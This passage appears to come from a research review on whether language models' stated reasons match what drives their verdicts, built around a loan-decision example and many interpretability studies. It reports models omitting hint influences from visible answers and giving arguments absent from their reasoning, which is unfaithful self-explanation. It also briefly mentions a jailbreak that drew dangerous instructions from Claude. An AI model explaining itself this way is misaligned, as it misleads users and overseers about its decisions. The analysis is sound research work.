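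Some of the remaining effect may also be reasonable. Part of the model's task is to judge whether an ideology is harmful or merely contested, and a doctor would want to know whether a patient will deteriorate today or in several months. A language model rated the rewrites highly for preserving the facts, but a rewrite can preserve every listed fact and still add a judgement or a deadline.

*FRAGILE*, a conference abstract about the same benchmark, says that choices moved in the intended direction and presents this as evidence that framing governs them. But in the design Hwang and colleagues describe, any choice that changes must move in that direction, because there are only two options and every framing favours the rejected one.

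The experiment measured the models' choices but not the reasons they would give for them. It also examined the models' intermediate layers, using a method that shows which words a layer leans towards as the model chooses. After the time frame changed, Mistral's layers leaned towards words such as "immediate" and "instantly". The framing therefore affected the computation in a way that matches its content, but this doesn't show whether the model would have cited urgency if asked for a reason.

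Hwang and colleagues also separated cases where the model's choice stayed the same but its probability changed by at least 15 points. Rationales from those cases would be especially useful, because differences in the reasons could be compared with the measured change in probability.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no overall effect from emotional appeals. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with explicit rules. A loan, for example, required a credit score of at least 680 and debt payments of no more than 40% of income. They added either an emotional plea or a neutral statement of similar length to each case, and told the model to ignore anything inadmissible. They kept the facts word for word the same, so the study tests the effect of added text rather than paraphrasing.

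Across six models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the emotional plea changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval: −2.3 to 2.1). Removing the instruction to ignore the plea made no clear difference in three open models.

Chun and Elkins still counted 759 changes in individual decisions between the two versions, 373 towards approval and 386 away from it. They report a rate of 6.3%, although their figures for individual models imply rates from 8.4% to 19.5%. They attribute the changes to random variation. The nearly even split supports this, but they don't report how often two runs of the same version disagreed.

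Chun and Elkins's findings conflict with those of Hwang and colleagues less than they first appear to. Chun and Elkins emphasise the net change in approvals, in which opposite movements cancel out, while Hwang and colleagues count every changed choice. The tasks also differ. A credit score of 672 fails a 680 threshold however sad the applicant's story is, but no threshold settles which of two obligations matters more. The framing experiment also put the slant in the case description, where a model can't easily ignore it.

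Chun and Elkins did collect reasons, requiring each response to cite the rules behind the decision and briefly explain it. They searched the explanations for 847 words associated with the emotional pleas and found none. This is weak evidence that the pleas had no influence, because the explanations for the 759 changed decisions contained none of these words either. They don't report whether the cited rules differed between the emotional and neutral versions when the decision was the same. Their records contain both, so this would be simple to check.

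The rules leave little room for such a difference anyway. The applicant with a score of 672 met every other requirement, so the score was the only correct reason to decline. The applicant in the lender's example spends 37.5% of income on debt payments, which is under the 40% limit, so a model given these rules could no longer correctly cite debt as its reason for declining, however the lender phrased the facts.

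## How wording can change the reasons and leave the verdict alone

Without fixed thresholds, several facts about the applicant could justify declining the loan, and the model has to pick two as its reasons. The prompt's wording could influence that choice directly, or it could change how much each fact counts in the decision.

### Two steps that depend on the wording

Suppose the model states its verdict first. For a case x, a wording w, a verdict v and a rationale r, the probability of the whole response is:

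P(v, r | x, w) = P(v | x, w) · P(r | x, w, v)

The first term is the probability of the verdict, given the application and the prompt's wording. The second is the probability of the rationale, given the application, the wording and the verdict the model has already written. The equation holds however the model reasons, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to calculate how likely a model is to give a particular answer.

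The wording appears in both terms. Comparing matched-verdict pairs fixes v at "decline" and isolates the second term. If the wording had no effect on that term, the expected excess shift would be zero, however much the wording changed the probability of declining. An excess shift above zero therefore means the wording affects the reasons in some way other than by changing the verdict.

Many prompts ask for the answer before the explanation, so the reasons a model gives also depend on the verdict it has already written. For example, one prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires a short answer followed by one to three sentences of reasoning. A model that has written "decline" will usually, but not always, go on to argue for declining.

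*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested this on fact-checking with LLaDA, a model that can fill in missing text in any order. The researchers inserted a wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the correct one. In another 50%, it supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). A second language model sorted the justifications, so these shares are approximate.

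LLaDA hadn't chosen those verdicts, and a model may defend its own verdicts more readily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the answer was labelled as its own, but not when it was attributed to another model. That experiment measured answers, not reasons, and neither study reworded the prompt while keeping the verdict fixed.

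### A small effect that only the reasons reveal

The wording can change the reasons without changing the verdict, even if both come from the same weighing of the facts. In the toy example below, each fact about the applicant pushes the model towards or away from "decline". The pushes add up to the log-odds of declining, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "decline". The contributions in Freedman and Toni's regression added up in the same way. Wording B makes the debt count for 0.5 less than wording A does and changes nothing else.

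| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Debt payments | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Short time in job | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Log-odds of "decline" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Probability of "decline" | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The change in wording lowers the probability of "decline" only from 0.95 to 0.92, so it is still by far the likelier verdict.

Suppose the model always gives the missed payments as its first reason. It then picks either the debt or the short time in the job as its second, and the log-odds of picking the debt equal the debt's push minus the job's. Under wording A, the difference is 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.55 for the debt and 0.45 for the job. Under wording B, the difference is −0.3, so the probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57. At temperature zero, the model declines the application under both wordings but gives the debt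 as its second reason under A and the short time in the job under B.

Both rationales are accurate in this example, because each names the two facts that pushed hardest towards the verdict. The wording changed the reasons but not the verdict because the two candidates for second place were nearly tied, while the verdict had a wide margin. A probability also changes less for a given change in log-odds when it is close to 0 or 1. For small changes, the rate is p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.25 at 0.55. If the application had started with log-odds of 0.4, the same change would have flipped the verdict, and the lender would have set the case aside.

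The reversal looks smaller over repeated runs. The probability of citing the debt falls by 0.12, which gives an expected excess shift of about 0.015 if the lender compares only the second reasons. A drop from 0.75 to 0.25 would produce an excess shift of 0.25, but that is a change of about 2.2 in log-odds. An effect of that size would also lower the probability of declining from 0.95 to 0.69. The model would still be more likely to decline, but at a temperature of 1 it would approve the loan in about three runs out of ten.

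The lender can check whether the verdict's probability shifts along with the reasons. If the reasons change a lot while the probability hardly moves, a change in how much one fact counts can't easily explain it, and the wording is probably affecting the rationale in some other way.

No study covered so far has measured both the verdict's log-odds and the cited factors across several wordings. The nearest evidence is from Freedman and Toni, who found that models most often named something other than the factor that drove their choice when the trade-off between attributes was close. Small effects would have the most influence there.

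### Other ways the reasons can change

The wording might also change the reasons without changing how much any fact counts towards the verdict, for example by making certain words more prominent. If the lender's instruction calls the document a "repayment form" rather than an "application form", the model may be more likely to write about repayments. Hwang and colleagues found a hint of this when a new time frame made Mistral's layers lean towards words like "immediate", but they didn't collect rationales. Whether a prompt's vocabulary changes the cited factors when the verdict stays the same appears to be untested.

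Alternatively, the wording may cue a familiar type of justification. A formal instruction might lead the model to write something like a bank's refusal letter, which would probably mention debt relative to income. A chatty one might produce something closer to a friend's advice to wait until the new job is more settled. The model could write either without using whatever produced "decline".

The best-known evidence that models can explain themselves this way comes from arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method of adding.

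Anthropic cautions that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Other models may also add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, proposes that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix and add by manipulating it. Neither account resembles the school method. The Claude example shows only that a stated method can differ from the traced one. It doesn't show what happens when the question is reworded, and Claude might well describe carrying the 1 however the question was worded.

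People do something similar. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made.

The opening words of a sentence can also lead the model to a familiar justification. Anthropic found that once Claude has begun a sentence, many of its internal features push it to finish grammatically and consistently. If one wording makes the rationale more likely to open with "The applicant's monthly", the next words will probably be about debt or income, and the applicant's time in the job is less likely to come up. The loan example is a guess, since Anthropic observed the effect in a prompt that tricked Claude into giving dangerous instructions.

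The model may also have more good reasons than it is asked to give. If four of the applicant's five facts count against the loan, any two of them truthfully answer a request for two reasons, so there are six possible pairs. Pawar and colleagues found that models often changed their lists even when given the same input again, which fits this explanation. They didn't test whether rewording changes which reasons a model selects when the verdict stays the same.

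When a model writes thinking text before its visible answer, researchers can partly observe how it selects which reasons to give. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 responses where the model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint, he searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

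| Where the keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the thinking text mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. That share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures overstate how often the models gave selective explanations. Many answers were just a letter, so there was no explanation to leave anything out of. The keywords also include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in thinking text thousands of tokens long. Young also acknowledges that the thinking text isn't a direct record of the computation, so the comparison is between two pieces of generated text.

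Longer answers are more informative. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked a question about diabetic patients and catheters. Its thinking text included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. Its answer instead contained an argument for the option in the hint, that diluted urine leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. According to Young, that argument never appeared in the thinking text.

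Rewording the loan prompt might affect this selection. The model's thinking text could cover all five facts under both wordings, while its answer keeps the debt under wording A and the time in the job under wording B. Young's results don't show whether this happens, because he didn't compare different wordings of a question and the hints add information.

### When the reasons come first

If the model writes its rationale before the verdict, the order of the two terms changes:

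P(r, v | x, w) = P(r | x, w) · P(v | x, w, r)

Suppose the rationale cites the applicant's debt under wording A and time in the job under wording B, and both end in "decline". The unchanged verdict shows only that switching between these reasons didn't change it. Each rationale may have been enough to produce the verdict, or the model might have declined the loan whatever reasons it wrote.

Written reasons can affect the verdict that follows. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* took the faulty justifications from its first test, kept them unchanged and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. LLaDA's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

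A rationale can also make the model much more certain. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) examined models trained to predict people's decisions, such as whether to use a coupon. After one of these models wrote a rationale of two to four sentences, its probability for the decision was below 0.02 or above 0.98 in 87% of the coupon cases. Without a rationale, the probabilities were spread out smoothly. If loan rationales have a similar effect, one about debt and one about job tenure could each make "decline" nearly certain, and a reader couldn't tell from the verdict that the reasons had changed.

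In the same study, predictions tracked one strongly predictive input less closely when they followed a rationale. The rationales mentioned that input in only 17% of coupon cases and 0.2% of grocery cases. Leaving a fact out of the rationale may therefore reduce that fact's influence on the verdict, but the study reports only a correlation and didn't test the effect by adding the fact back.

However, the verdict doesn't have to depend on the rationale. The application and the instruction are still in the text when the model generates "decline", so it can draw on them directly. Models normally have no restriction against this, but *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) proposes an optional one that stops a model's final claim from bypassing its rationale.

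A model may also favour an answer before it has written any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted models' final answers from their internal activity before the reasoning began. When the researchers altered that activity to push a model towards a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes used false premises or reached a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

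Zhang and colleagues measured when this preference becomes stable. They mostly used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines, ending with its verdict. At every token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues calculated the log-odds of "yes" over "no" from the model's own probabilities. They considered the model committed from the first point where its eventual answer had a probability of at least 0.88 and after which it didn't favour the other answer before the verdict.

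| Task | Average token where the verdict appears | Average tokens between commitment and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17 |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 54 | 20 |
| Same task, other words for yes and no | 41 | 17 |
| Which of two sums is larger? | 37 | 31 |

In the last task, the preference was usually stable after about five tokens. It predicted the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure whether the model had worked out the truth.

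The text after this point could vary without changing the verdict, so the wording could affect the reasons. But an early commitment can be reasonable. For example, if one of the five lines states the total, the model has good grounds for its answer well before the verdict line. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the later text is unfaithful, and they didn't compare reasons between prompts. The gap was also shorter when they repeated the experiment with stricter templates. Altering the model's internal activity rarely flipped its preferred answer, so the measurement may not capture what controls the verdict.

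The prompt can also affect how early a rationale reveals its conclusion. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models compare options in different contexts, and recorded where in the reasoning they first used a word such as "winner" or "outperforms". In a news context, the first such word appeared on average 50% to 61% of the way through, compared with 61% to 79% in the other contexts. A rationale that comes before the final verdict may therefore reveal it halfway through and give the remaining reasons afterwards. The study didn't restrict this comparison to responses that reached the same verdict.

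### What stays stable inside the model

The toy example assumed that the wording changed how much the debt counted. The wording might instead change only how the model expresses its assessment. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this for yes-or-no questions. The models judged whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, or whether a response was safe. The material stayed the same while the instructions changed, for example from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

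A model's internal state just before it gives a verdict can be represented as a long list of numbers. Jang and colleagues built a simple predictor that used these numbers to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then compared the internal states for the same material under different instructions and found that they differed mainly along a small set of directions, typically eight. They removed those directions from the predictor.

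The predictor's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original predictor scored 0.815 under the ordinary question but only 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. With the directions removed, it scored 0.802 on the second question, almost matching the 0.805 of a predictor built specifically for that question.

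In the most relevant test, Jang and colleagues built a predictor of a model's own verdicts, rather than the correct answers, under the ordinary question. They then applied it to the model's internal states under the negated question. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, the predictor still ranked the ordinary verdicts with a score of 0.953. The original assessment could therefore still be read from the internal states even though the model gave the opposite verdict.

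The instructions seem to interfere late in the computation. Halfway through the models' layers, the original predictor scored 0.78 to 0.79 under the ordinary question, the negated one and a version in which "No" meant correct. Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.81 under the ordinary question but only 0.63 to 0.65 under the other two.

The reverse happened to the lender, whose verdict stayed the same while the reasons changed. Wordings A and B also differ much less than a question and its negation. The predictor had trouble mainly when an instruction reversed the meaning of an answer, and replacing "Yes" and "No" with letters made little difference. Jang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on short verdicts, without rationales. Their predictor recovers a single yes-or-no assessment but not the facts it was based on. A loan model's assessment could be just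 as stable while its ranking of debt and job tenure changed.

Researchers also can't assume that a predictor built under one wording will work under another. Within a single version of the prompt, Zhang and colleagues could predict their model's preference from its internal state with a correlation of about 0.95. For the reworded prompt, predictors built only on the other versions reached about 0.38 to 0.44. The preference could still be read from the model's internal state under the reworded prompt, but the model represented it differently.

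Evidence on longer responses comes from mathematics. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight open models solve problems, then ran each solution back through the model and recorded how active each part of the model was. A program sorted these records into groups without information about the problems' topics. Two language models judged that the solutions in 77% to 82% of the groups shared a specific approach, such as checking a finite list of cases, compared with 6% to 11% of randomly assembled groups.

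They then wrote two paraphrases for each of 50 problems, along with prompts that asked for particular approaches. For seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases produced a solution in the same group as the original wording did, compared with only 48% for Mistral-7B. When the prompts asked for different approaches, 60% to 96% of problems had solutions in more than one group.

The contrast is smaller than it looks from those figures, because Goudarzi and colleagues counted each paraphrase separately but counted a problem as changed if any of its approach prompts landed in a different group. For Qwen2.5-7B, 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original group, so between 16% and 32% of problems had at least one paraphrase that didn't, compared with 64% for approach prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same calculation gives 30% to 60% for paraphrases, compared with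 84% for approach prompts.

Most paraphrases therefore don't change the broad pattern of activity, but a sizeable minority do. Goudarzi and colleagues didn't compare only solutions with the same final answer, so some of the changes may have come with a different answer. They also took the records from the written solutions, so a change in the text could alter the record by itself. Two rationales for declining a loan could easily fall into the same group but cite different facts, because both would take the same general approach, listing the applicant's weaknesses.

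## What the change shows about how the verdict was reached

A model that declines the same loan under two wordings but gives different reasons has not necessarily made the reasons up. Only the wording changed and the verdict stayed the same, but this does not prove that the reasons came from the wording rather than from the decision.

If the lender has measured an excess shift, this argument is right that the wording affected the reasons, because nothing else differed between the prompts. But the wording could have done so by changing how much each fact counted. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that the same verdict implies the same process.

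Different processes can reach the same verdict. Suppose one lender declines anyone who missed two payments last year, and another declines anyone with less than a year in their job. Both would decline an applicant who meets both conditions, and both could truthfully explain why. The difference between their processes would show only with another applicant, such as someone who missed two payments but has ten years in the job. One matching verdict is therefore weak evidence that two processes are the same. Matching verdicts on hundreds of varied applications would be much stronger evidence.

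Some tests of faithfulness rely on a similar premise. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as the "prediction assumption", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). The assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The argument about the loan depends on the "only if" half, and the two lenders are a counterexample to that half.

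### Four explanations for the change

Suppose the lender asks for one reason instead of two. The model gives the missed payments as its reason under wording A and the short time in the job under wording B.

The missed payments may drive the verdict under both wordings, while wording B just prompts the model to add a sentence about jobs. If so, the rationale under wording B is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

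But the factors that determined the verdict may have changed along with the reasons. If the missed payments count most under wording A and the job counts most under wording B, both rationales are faithful. The wording is then changing how the model decides, which can't be seen from the unchanged verdict. A lender might find this more worrying than an unfaithful rationale, because someone with missed payments and a long-held job could get a different verdict under each wording.

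Both facts may also matter under both wordings. If so, a model asked for only one reason has to leave the other out. Each rationale is then accurate but incomplete, and the applicant would be wrong to treat the fact it names as the only problem.

The wording may instead change which question the model answers, for example from "What is the strongest point against the applicant?" to "Which fact would have to change for you to approve the loan?"

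The answers to those two questions can differ a lot. In their study of database records, Teofili and colleagues asked models to score the importance of each field and, in the same response, to edit a pair of records so that the verdict would flip. The fields that ChatGPT-5 edited carried 72% to 78% of the total importance it had assigned, depending on the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 28% to 43%. Poor edits can't easily explain this difference, because Claude's edits flipped the verdict more reliably than ChatGPT-5's. So a model can rate one field as the most important but change another to reverse the same verdict.

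### Measuring the drivers under each wording

To find out which explanation is right, the lender has to measure what drives the verdict under each wording without relying on the rationales. It can do this with necessity scores. The lender changes "missed two payments" to "missed no payments", keeps the other four facts the same, and runs the application ten times under each wording. The score is the share of runs in which the verdict changes from "decline" to "approve". The lender then restores the missed payments, changes eight months in the job to eight years, and repeats the runs. It also runs the original application ten times under each wording to check that the model reliably declines it.

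The table shows three invented results, as the number of verdicts out of ten that flip.

| | Wording A: missed payments | Wording A: time in job | Wording B: missed payments | Wording B: time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers stay the same | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Drivers change | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Both facts matter | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If changing the missed payments flips seven verdicts and changing the job flips one under both wordings, the switch to citing the job is unfaithful, because the model cites a fact that hardly affects its decision and omits one that affects it much more. If the counts reverse when the wording changes, the wording changed how the model reached its verdict, and each rationale cites the fact that mattered most. If both facts flip many verdicts under both wordings, both rationales are partly right.

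Ten runs are enough to detect differences this large. If two facts had the same true score, a split as uneven as seven and one would occur about 2% of the time. With five facts, the lender needs 100 edited runs and 20 unedited ones for each application.

A change in the question has no row of its own, because how to check it depends on what the model took the lender to be asking. Necessity scores are suitable if the question was what would have to change. If it was which fact would justify a refusal by itself, the lender needs sufficiency scores. To get these, the lender keeps one fact, replaces the other four with "unknown", and counts how often the model still declines. If the job had a necessity score of 1 in 10 but a sufficiency score of 9 in 10, citing it would be bad advice about what to fix but a fair answer about what could justify declining. If the model took the question to be what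 a loan officer would normally say, neither score measures whether it answered well.

All the necessity scores could also be close to zero. An applicant with several serious weaknesses may still get "decline" after the lender fixes any one of them, and matched-verdict pairs come mostly from clear cases like this. In the toy example from the previous section, the wording changed which of two facts counted more, but at temperature zero, removing any single fact would leave the verdict at "decline" under both wordings. At a temperature of 1 under wording A, removing the debt would lead to approval in 12% of runs, and removing the job in 10%. The lender would need about 4,000 runs of each to detect that difference reliably. Changing two facts at once would help, as would recording the probability of "decline" instead of counting how often the verdict changes.

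The size of an edit also affects whether the verdict changes. Pawar and colleagues tested this on two Claude models when measuring necessity scores for recommendations of financial advisers. Changing the first-cited fact to its most different valid value changed the recommendation 57.3% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a similar value. The lender therefore can't say that one fact matters more than another without considering how far each one moved. For example, changing eight months in a job to eight years is a bigger edit than changing it to a year. Comparing the same fact between wordings is safer, provided that the edit is identical.

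The lender can avoid part of the test by varying only the wording of a follow-up "why?" question, as in the design borrowed from Kalyvas and colleagues. That wording can't affect a decision the model has already made, so any excess shift must come from how the model answers the question.

### What the interventions have found

A limited search found no study that measured every factor's score under several wordings and kept only matching verdicts, although one may exist. Pawar and colleagues provide the most detailed scores, but for only one main prompt. Four of their eight models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning, so they tested five distinct models. For each client, they changed the 18 facts one at a time and counted how often the recommended adviser changed in three runs. They then kept one fact, replaced the other 17 with a marker for unknown values, and counted how often the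 recommendation stayed the same. For the prompts that the models rated for risk, they instead deleted or kept whole risky passages.

| | Recommending an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between cited order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between cited order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
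| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations compare the order of the three cited factors with the order of their scores. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.014 (Claude Haiku 4.5 on necessity in the risk ratings) to 0.755 (Gemini 3.5 Flash on sufficiency in the same task). A random order would give an average correlation of zero, so the order the models gave carries some information, though often not much.

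The 57.6% makes the models' choices look worse than they were, because it compares the strongest of 15 uncited facts with the weakest of three cited ones. If all 18 facts had different scores, a model that picked three at random would have only a 1 in 816 chance of leaving no higher-scoring fact uncited. Ties improve those odds, because three runs allow only four possible scores. The models still chose much better than chance, but they didn't reliably choose the top three. The rates for risky prompts are lower partly because each prompt contained only three or four risks, which usually left one or none uncited.

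Many facts seem to have affected the recommendations about equally. The three cited facts had an average necessity score of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring uncited facts averaged 0.561. The second figure is probably a little too high, since picking the best of 15 scores favours facts that scored well by chance in three runs. Still, a model could cite three different facts and its rationale would be almost as accurate. On this task, a change in the cited factors could easily mean that each rationale lists only some of the facts that affected the recommendation.

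The results also show that the ranking of the cited facts depends on the question asked. For advisers, the necessity and sufficiency rankings had an average correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. Pawar and colleagues asked the model to consider both whether changing a fact would alter the outcome and whether the fact alone would determine it, then to give a single ranking. Prompts that emphasised different questions could produce different rankings, and both could be accurate.

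None of this shows whether changing the wording changes how much each fact influences the verdict. A fact that scored 0.7 under the main prompt might score 0.2 under a paraphrase, and the only way to find out is to repeat the interventions with the paraphrase.

Teofili and colleagues tested the faithfulness of field rankings from three prompts. They removed the highest-ranked fields from the records in steps, from 10% to 90% of the fields, and measured how quickly the model's F1 score fell, which should happen fast if the ranking is faithful. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, rankings were significantly more faithful when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included solved examples than when it made a plain request.

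For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these rankings differed a lot between prompts, but their faithfulness did not differ significantly. This could be because several fields mattered and each ranking put different ones first, because the fields driving the verdict changed with the prompt, or because all the rankings were equally poor. The comparison covered only ten datasets, so it could have missed a moderate difference in faithfulness. The scores are averages over whole datasets, and no separate scores for each field under each prompt are available to distinguish between these explanations.

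*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behaviour. The researchers asked models that take both images and text what answer they would give if one of the two were missing, then removed that input and recorded the actual answer. The prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers also tried four other wordings on two of the models. On a set of films, the wording that left out the remark about repeating the answer raised the median rate of predicted changes from 10.3% to 32.0%.

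The researchers reworded only the request for the report, so the large shift was in what the models predicted about themselves. This resembles a case where the stated reasons change with the prompt's wording while the causes of the verdict stay the same, although the remark is more than a change of wording because it suggests which answer to expect. Rewording didn't reverse the overall finding. In 52 of 64 comparisons with the alternative wordings, the models changed their answers more often than they had predicted, and in only four they changed them less often.

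### Whether paraphrasing moves the drivers

The most relevant evidence comes from a study that measured the importance of individual words instead of examining written reasons. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. To find the most important word in each text, they deleted each word in turn and recorded which deletion most reduced the probability of the original label. They then edited the text, but not the instruction, and repeated the measurement to see whether the most important word had changed.

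The edits included typos, deleted words, shuffled words and two kinds of paraphrase (synonym replacement, and translation into German and back). For the four Llama and Qwen models, the paraphrases changed the most important word in only about 2% of cases, which suggests that paraphrasing a case usually doesn't change its main driver. If the same were true of loans, a large change in reasons after a paraphrase would be hard to justify by a change in drivers.

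There are several reasons to be careful with that 2%. At the lightest setting, the study's synonym formula replaces nothing in texts of fewer than 20 words, which include many of the short reviews. When several words tied for importance, the study counted the first one in the text as the top word. If a model is almost certain of its label, removing any single word may barely affect it, and the resulting ties could make its top word look stable. Sentiment can also depend on one strong word, such as "terrible", whereas a loan decision combines several facts.

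The same study provides evidence against the missing premise. BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older classifiers, kept the same label after at least 98.8% of edits on every dataset. But in about 47% of the cases where the label stayed the same, the most important word changed. The rate for the Llama and Qwen models was 7.5% to 13.3%. Some of these changes were unavoidable because an edit could delete the most important word, but the results still show that the same label doesn't guarantee that the same word mattered most.

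### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's rationales are quite useful for predicting its verdicts on similar cases. They should be of little use for this if they came only from the surface of the prompt. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about medical patients, employees, moral dilemmas and other cases, and gave a rationale for each answer. The researchers paired each case with a similar one, which in most datasets was a real case that differed in no more than two facts. Five models, four of them from the same eighteen, then predicted the original model's verdict on the similar case, once with its rationale for the first verdict and once without.

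The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7% of the possible gain. Across the 18 models, this percentage ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any reasonable explanation might help with prediction, whether or not it describes the model's own process. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was consistent across all five model families, which is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model.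 But another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time in the job, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time in the job. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about this second employee when given its first explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Sonnet's. The different reasons for the first verdict reflected a real difference in how the two models decided. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and it compares two models rather than two wordings.

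For the ten models reported separately, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and the reason it gave was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer changed to swerving. The average gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes cases, so the overall figures may not apply to other kinds of decision.

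Rewording the prompts had little effect on the gain. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B three versions of the prompts for heart disease, income and breast cancer. For heart disease, the gain was 27.4% when the prompt addressed the model as a diagnosis assistant, 29.9% as a physician and 26.3% as a cardiologist, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. This check covers only one model, and the versions differ mainly in the role they assign.

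A good second test for the lender would be a version of the swap between models. An observer would predict the model's verdicts under wording B, using the rationale from wording B for some applications and the rationale from wording A for others. If the wording changes which factors drive the verdict, and the rationales reflect that change, the rationales from wording B should help the observer more. If both sets help equally, the change in reasons probably doesn't reflect a change in how the model decides.

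### Reporting trained preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that models can report what drives their choices, in this case preferences instilled by training. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character faced one type of choice, such as between two flats, and the options differed on five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so a character might prefer low ceilings or a noisy street. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

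The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the original models' guesses correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations.

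After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that weren't in those examples. Accuracy also improved on choices for which the models hadn't been trained to have preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

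These results are evidence against the claim that a model's stated reasons are never connected to what drives its choices, but they don't show that the model finds the weights behind those choices by introspection. Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model to choose in a certain way might also teach it to describe itself that way. The further training may also teach a model to do more than repeat its examples, as it did in *Introspective Coupling*.

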